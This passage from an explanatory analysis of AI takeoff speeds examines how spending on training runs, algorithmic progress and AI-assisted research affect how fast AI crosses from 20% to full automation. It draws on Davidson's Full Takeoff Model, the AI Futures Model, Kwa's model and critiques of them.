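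That second possibility would also help explain why progress sped up in 2026. Research budgets kept rising while the largest known training run stayed the same size, so developers could afford more experiments close to full scale. AI's help with research could also explain the speedup, and public data isn't enough to separate the two effects.

There is some evidence that important methods need scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that one of the biggest gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The Transformer's advantage grows as developers scale up. Another gain came in 2022, when developers corrected a mistake in how they divided compute between larger models and more data.

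Davidson gives a hypothetical example of the same effect. Mixture of experts, a technique in which a model uses only some of its parts for each token, might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale could easily dismiss it, and the larger test would use 100,000 times as much compute.

Scale-dependent gains are a second link between compute and algorithmic progress, separate from experiments. As training runs grow, some methods invented years ago save more compute than they used to, and this counts as algorithmic progress. That part of the progress stops if runs stop growing, even if researchers are as productive as ever.

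In Davidson's hypothetical comparison of 2025 and 2026 methods, holding the size of the training run constant cut the measured gain from 0.52 to 0.40 OOMs. If a similar share of real progress came from growing runs, flat spending would make a crossing in the 0.6-and-0.5 example take about 1.8 times as long, rather than 1.6 times. Davidson expects the true effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months and training compute grows little between measurements.

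Nobody knows how much of recent algorithmic progress depends on scale. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. Recent open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use many of the untested ones, including newer forms of mixture of experts and ways to compress what a model keeps in memory. Some of these might work just as well in small models.

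Estimates of the overall rate differ just as widely. Algorithmic progress in pretraining was about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, close to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it can also include gains from training after pretraining. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies, and guesses that they come from comparing the compute used for a new model with the compute the old algorithms would have needed at the larger scale. That comparison includes the part of algorithmic progress that depends on scale.

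If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year and the other measured rates are unchanged, a 4-OOM crossing takes 2.3 years with rising spending. With flat spending, it takes 3.4 years if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth, and nearly 10 if it slows in proportion to compute growth. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress therefore shortens every crossing but makes it more important to know what drives that progress.

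The evidence best fits a partial slowdown in algorithmic progress. Developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, which suggests that experiments contribute substantially. But the rule that algorithmic progress slows in exact proportion to compute growth depends on leaving out researchers, and time horizons have already deviated from it. If spending stopped growing for a sustained period, a multiplier of two to three seems more plausible at the measured rates than either 1.8 or 4.2. The multiplier for short crossings would be near the bottom of that range, because the full effect on algorithms takes a year or more to appear.

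### When AI does the research

AI that does research could weaken the link between compute growth and algorithmic progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive to have this effect, because they still need compute to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, rather than METR's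 80%, arguing that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute to keep up with more productive researchers. In Tadepalli's formula, algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, tenfold labour would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, at least until new ideas became harder to find. By the same formula, a developer that lost 90% of its research compute would need about 6.6 times as much labour to make up for it, and any AI supplying that labour would also need chips to run on.

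## How strong is the effect in simulations of takeoff?

Simulations can include AI speeding up the research that produces its successors, which the toy model leaves out. In Davidson's simulations, this speedup shortens the crossing more than the spending ramp seems to. But no published simulation appears to have changed only the point at which spending saturates, so the evidence on the ramp comes from indirect comparisons.

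### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy in small steps of time. Its core, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, is three equations: one for ordinary goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each equation calculates output from human workers, equipment and the AIs that work alongside them. A step of the simulation goes like this:

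1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending on the largest training run to get effective compute.
2. Look up what share of tasks AI can perform at that level, and check that there are enough chips to replace the people who do them.
3. Give those tasks to AI, move the human workers to the remaining tasks, and calculate the new output.
4. Use the extra research to improve algorithms and chips, and the larger economy to pay for a larger training run in the next step.

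Once investors wake up, at 6% automation, the largest training run's share of the world's chips climbs to a ceiling, and spending on the run then doubles about every three years. According to Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, the separate limit of 1% of world GDP rarely matters, because simulated AI usually reaches full automation before training runs cost that much. Saturation in this model is therefore mild, and at the toy model's rates spending still grows by about 26% a year after it, compared with 2.6-fold a year during the ramp.

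AI's success raises spending only by making the economy grow. If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in spending on the largest run rises by four percentage points.

The model's code calculates the threshold for each level of automation from the compute requirement and the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's central values give these thresholds:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP needed |
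|---|---|
| 6% (investors wake up) | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% (takeoff starts) | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

Investors recognize AI's potential when effective compute is still 1.3 OOMs below the start of the crossing. At the toy model's fast rate, closing that gap takes a little under two years, during which the largest training run uses up nearly 0.6 OOMs of spending headroom.

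If AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a sector, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Output can rise further because AIs can far outnumber the workers they replace, but the tasks that still need people limit the increase. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the factor is at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating half of them by between 2 and 8. In software research, a shortage of chips for experiments can also limit the gain.

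### Simulations with high and low requirements

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with a median compute requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In each run, they drew the other inputs at random from ranges between a conservative and an aggressive value. They then repeated this with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP. The table gives the years from 20% to 100% automation, first for the whole economy and then for hardware and software research alone.

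| Percentile | Economy, 10³⁶ | Economy, 10³¹ | Research, 10³⁶ | Research, 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

Lowering the median requirement by 5 OOMs shortens the median crossing for the whole economy by 1.2 years, or about 40%, and halves the 90th percentile.

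Slow takeoff was also more common with the higher requirement when takeoff was measured by economic growth. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff was slow by Christiano's test of output doublings in 74% of the simulations with the higher requirement and 49% of those with the lower one.

The true difference may be larger than the table shows, because the durations cover only simulations that reached full automation by 2100. At least a tenth of the high-requirement simulations failed to do so, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others. The excluded simulations probably had a larger share of slow crossings.

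For research tasks, the median falls by only 0.6 years, and the 10th percentile hardly changes. This counts somewhat against the spending argument, because the same training runs take AI across both gaps, so a powerful spending ramp should shorten the time to cross each one. The comparison isn't exact, because AI often reaches 20% of research tasks before it reaches 20% of the economy's, so it may cross part of the research gap before investors ramp up spending.

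Results also differ between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median crossing of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, and a median date of 2045 for full automation instead of 2043. The 0.7-year difference in the crossing is more than half the effect of lowering the requirement.

### Separating spending from the size of the gap

Much of the 1.2-year difference probably comes from a smaller gap. Davidson set up the simulations so that low requirements tend to come with small gaps. He also redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which excludes many combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap. In the first set of simulations, the redrawing reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 OOMs.

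The summary doesn't give the median gap for the second set. Davidson's best guess for a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP was a gap of 2–3 OOMs, so 2.5–3 OOMs seems reasonable for 10³¹. If the average speed stayed the same, this gap would shorten the 2.9-year crossing by 0.3 to 0.7 years. Other factors, including the ramp, would then account for the remaining 0.5 to 0.9 years of the difference.

Davidson also linked low requirements to fast growth in AI investment, because investment is easier to multiply from a lower base. This is plausible and resembles the argument about headroom, but the simulations aren't evidence for it, because he entered it as a correlation between the inputs. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations too strong, which would make extreme outcomes too common. He also never drew values outside the conservative-to-aggressive range, which makes extreme outcomes too rare.

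The nearest thing to a separate test of spending is an analysis that moves each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stay fixed. Davidson ranked the seven inputs that matter most for takeoff speed. The compute requirement came first and the gap second. The others were:

- how much progress slows when more researchers work in parallel
- how much better software gets with more research
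- how much easier research is to automate than other work
- how much the remaining human tasks hold research back
- how far longer thinking can replace a larger training run

None of the seven sets how fast spending grows or where it stops. This suggests spending is a secondary influence, but Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the analysis superficial.

Changing one input at a time can also hide effects that depend on the other inputs. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's report, raises this objection and recommends averaging each input's effect over many settings of the others. Spending headroom speeds up the crossing of a narrow effective compute gap much more than a wide one, so a test with a 4-OOM gap would miss the cases where the spending ramp matters most. Davidson attributes takeoffs of under a year partly to spending ramps across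 narrow gaps and partly to AI that has already automated much of AI research.

### The ramp compared with AI's help

Davidson puts the typical speed-up from AI's help at 2.5 times, and a simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the share of tasks that AI can't yet do would fall at a constant rate if people did all the research, and that the speed of research is inversely proportional to that share. Progress is then twice as fast when half the tasks remain and ten times as fast when a tenth remain. Going from 80% of tasks remaining to none would take 0.8 units of time at the constant rate, but with AI's help it takes 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast.

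The full report gives the number of years from 20% to 100% automation in several scenarios. For the medium scenario without AI's help, it gives 14 years, while the summary gives 12.

| Scenario | Economy, without AI's help | Economy, with it | Research, without AI's help | Research, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16.5 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 14.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Long | 63.6 | 15.7 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
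| Medium, aggressive inputs | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Medium, conservative inputs | 46.5 | 27.0 | 49.4 | 32.3 |

The names probably refer to how soon AI arrives, so the short scenario would have a lower compute requirement than the medium one. If so, the lower requirement did not shorten the economy-wide crossing without AI's help, which took 16.5 years in the short scenario and 14 in the medium one. A likely reason is that AI learns to do the work before there are enough chips to replace all the workers, which Davidson notes can happen when the requirement is low. Replacing researchers takes far fewer chips, and the short scenario is faster for research tasks, at 8.8 years against 12.5.

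Spending may explain little of even that difference. Elsewhere, Davidson pairs a requirement of 10³³ FLOP with a gap of 3 OOMs, and a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with a gap of 4. If the short and medium scenarios use those pairs, the smaller gap alone would cut 12.5 years to 9.4, and only about half a year of the difference would be due to the spending ramp.

Davidson also estimated that effective compute grows by an average of about 1.3 OOMs a year during a typical crossing, with 0.8 coming from algorithms, 0.3 from spending and 0.2 from cheaper compute. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 OOMs takes 2.7 years to cross. If spending stayed flat and the other two contributed the same growth, it would take 3.5 years. Rising spending therefore makes the crossing about 1.3 times as fast, roughly half the speed-up from AI's help.

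The ramp matters most early in the crossing, before AI has sped up research much. The next table uses the median doubling times from Davidson's simulations. The last column adds the growth from hardware and algorithms. This sum is approximate because the two medians can come from different simulations.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Combined growth (OOMs a year) |
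|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 0.2 |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 0.2 |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 2.5 |

In the toy model, a rising share of the world's chips adds about 0.3 OOMs a year. Five years before full automation, that would more than double the growth from hardware and algorithms. One year before, it would increase that growth by only about an eighth.

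In the toy model, the ramp's effect is at most 1.75 times, which is also less than the 2.5 times from AI's help. But if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, the ramp could matter about as much as AI's help. The two effects reinforce each other, since larger training runs bring useful AI researchers sooner.

### What later models add

An early-2025 update of Davidson's model lowered the compute requirement for full automation to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 3.7 OOMs below Davidson's original estimate. The update kept the gap between 1% and 100% automation at 6 OOMs. It started from a judgement that the AI systems of 2024, trained on about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

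The update also used the faster measured growth in effective compute, so its results don't isolate the effect of spending. With both changes, the time from investors waking up to full automation fell from about four years to two or three. That period is slightly longer than takeoff, because investors wake up before AI reaches the 20% mark.

The result still suggests an upper limit on the effect of the lower requirement. If the lower requirement accounted for the whole reduction, it shortened the period by a factor of 1.3 to 2. Its own contribution was probably smaller, since faster growth in compute and algorithms should have helped too.

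Each change had a clearer effect on when AI arrives. The lower requirement alone moved full automation from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The update included separate scenarios in which compute growth slows from 2025, because its creator doubted that companies would spend close to $1 trillion on training and running a model unless full automation looked very near. It did not compare those scenarios with otherwise identical ones without a slowdown.

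In the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster when advanced AI arrives earlier, but this is weak evidence for an effect of the spending ramp. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates what would happen if AI fully automated AI research and then improved only at choosing and interpreting experiments, with no additional compute. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling of research speed would take less than about 70% as long as the previous one. That share is 35% among simulations in which AI matches the best human coders in 2027.

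Because that measure holds compute fixed, the difference between 17% and 35% can't come from spending during takeoff. The forecasters attribute it mainly to inputs that make automation more powerful both before and after AI masters coding. They also assumed AIs that improve quickly at coding tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments.

Compute growth still affects takeoff in the model. In the median case, if the stock of chips were fixed and AI improved only its choice of experiments, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Very slow takeoffs became less common when the forecasters added compute growth, which their earlier model lacked. If spending levelled off before takeoff, some of those slow cases would presumably return. The forecasters' later estimate for a sudden 90% cut in research compute also shows that the model is sensitive to compute.

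The dates in the AI Futures Model depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa published a simpler model with eight parameters. In it, algorithmic efficiency S improves at the rate

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

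Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, and C is the available compute. Researchers work only on tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets more of their effort as f rises. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

The model gives a rough estimate of the effect of slower compute growth. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, ζ about 0.69 and β 0.65. With these values, permanently lowering compute growth by 1 OOM a year would eventually lower algorithmic growth by ζ ÷ β, or about 1.1 OOMs a year. The slowdown Kwa assumes for 2030 lowers compute growth by 0.11 OOMs a year, which would lower growth in algorithmic efficiency by about 0.12 OOMs a year in the long run.

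The full effect would take years to appear, but the median simulation reaches 99% automation in mid-2032. By then, the developer has about half the compute it would have had on the old trend. Because the slowdown begins only two or three years before the end of the crossing, it has limited time to make the crossing longer.

Kwa's assumptions about automation imply that going from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating 99% takes between 4 and 11 OOMs of effective compute. The lower figure is close to Davidson's best guess for the whole economy, and the higher one is above his range. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slower automation and a higher β delayed the 99% date most. But every simulation used the same compute path, so the results do not show how much a different spending ramp would matter. Kwa also intended the model to forecast arrival dates rather than takeoff speeds.

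Whitfill and colleagues compared forecasts with and without a compute slowdown, but they were forecasting time horizons rather than takeoff. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and it can't show how far AI's help with research would make up for the slowdown.

### Criticisms that bear on spending

Davidson acknowledges that the Full Takeoff Model makes "hacky assumptions" about investment and doesn't represent what investors stand to gain or lose. In the model, spending keeps rising after investors wake up to AI's potential, however disappointing the returns are. The model therefore can't capture one way takeoff could be slow despite a low compute requirement: investors might pull out if a shortage of good training data stalled AI after it had automated the easy tasks.

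The way the model times the wake-up can also give odd results. Suppose new evidence shows that full automation needs 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, but that AI can still do 20% of tasks at 10³². The gap becomes 7 OOMs, and the code spreads out the tasks below the 20% mark in proportion. AI then reaches the 6% mark earlier, so investment rises about 2.5 years sooner, even though nothing suggests that the easy tasks are easier. Davidson defends the general approach by arguing that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, the ones below it probably are too.

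With this change, the original model gives a takeoff of about 8.6 years. A version of the code that leaves the easier thresholds unchanged gives about 11 years. That version also raises the threshold for automating half of all tasks from 10³⁵ FLOP to about 5 × 10³⁶, so part of the extra time comes from AI helping less during takeoff.

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that automation will raise GDP by less than Davidson expects, which would leave less money for AI. If automating a set of tasks multiplied GDP by 1.5 instead of 2, spending at a fixed share of GDP would be 25% lower, or about 0.12 OOMs. That loss is small compared with the possible 1–2 OOM rise in the largest run's share of chips. Kannegieter also accepted Davidson's reply that investors could put a larger share of GDP into AI, and they have since done so.

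The same review argues that extra money will buy less progress than the model predicts, because rival companies duplicate each other's secret work and a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones. In Davidson's default settings, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kannegieter tried a much harsher setting, in which doubling effort makes progress only about 7% faster, and full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. A commenter found that the delay was only two or three years with settings that made AI arrive sooner. Others objected that AI assistants that make every researcher faster don't create the same duplication as hiring more researchers. These results concern arrival dates, but the penalty on added research effort also ranks third among the inputs that affect takeoff speed.

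A war over Taiwan would interrupt chip supply however much money was available. Kannegieter estimated that it would delay AI by about 20 months, the time another company would need to catch up with TSMC. Prediction markets in 2023 gave a 30% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030. If the interruption came before AI reached the 20% mark, it would mostly postpone takeoff. If it came during takeoff, it could add most of those 20 months to a median takeoff of about three years. One reply was that new American factories would reduce the risk after about five years.

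Some critics suggest that the model understates the importance of spending. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that the model leaves out scale-dependent gains from algorithms. It cites a comparison in which, when a Transformer's training compute grows 10-fold, an LSTM's must grow about 15-fold to match it. At that rate, 0.5 OOMs of extra spending on Transformers would be worth about 0.6 OOMs on LSTMs. The review extrapolates this across the 12 OOMs between the training runs of the time and Davidson's requirement, and finds that one such change in design could make algorithms about 150 times more efficient than the model predicts. But this estimate rests on a single pair of designs, and the relation may not hold over such a wide range.

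According to the same review, the gap may be wider than 4 OOMs, because Davidson averages several minimum values as if they were best guesses. A wider gap would make takeoff longer, and a spending ramp could cover a smaller share of it. One check proposed in the review is whether the model, started in 2012, would have predicted the following decade. The years since publication are a partial test, and effective compute has grown much faster than the model originally forecast.

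Finally, the model doesn't distinguish AI chips from other computer chips, which Davidson calls a weakness. Its total for the world's computing power therefore includes chips in phones and office computers, which a developer couldn't use for training. If the simulated training run can expand into that capacity, the model overstates how much the run can grow, and so overstates the effect of the ramp.
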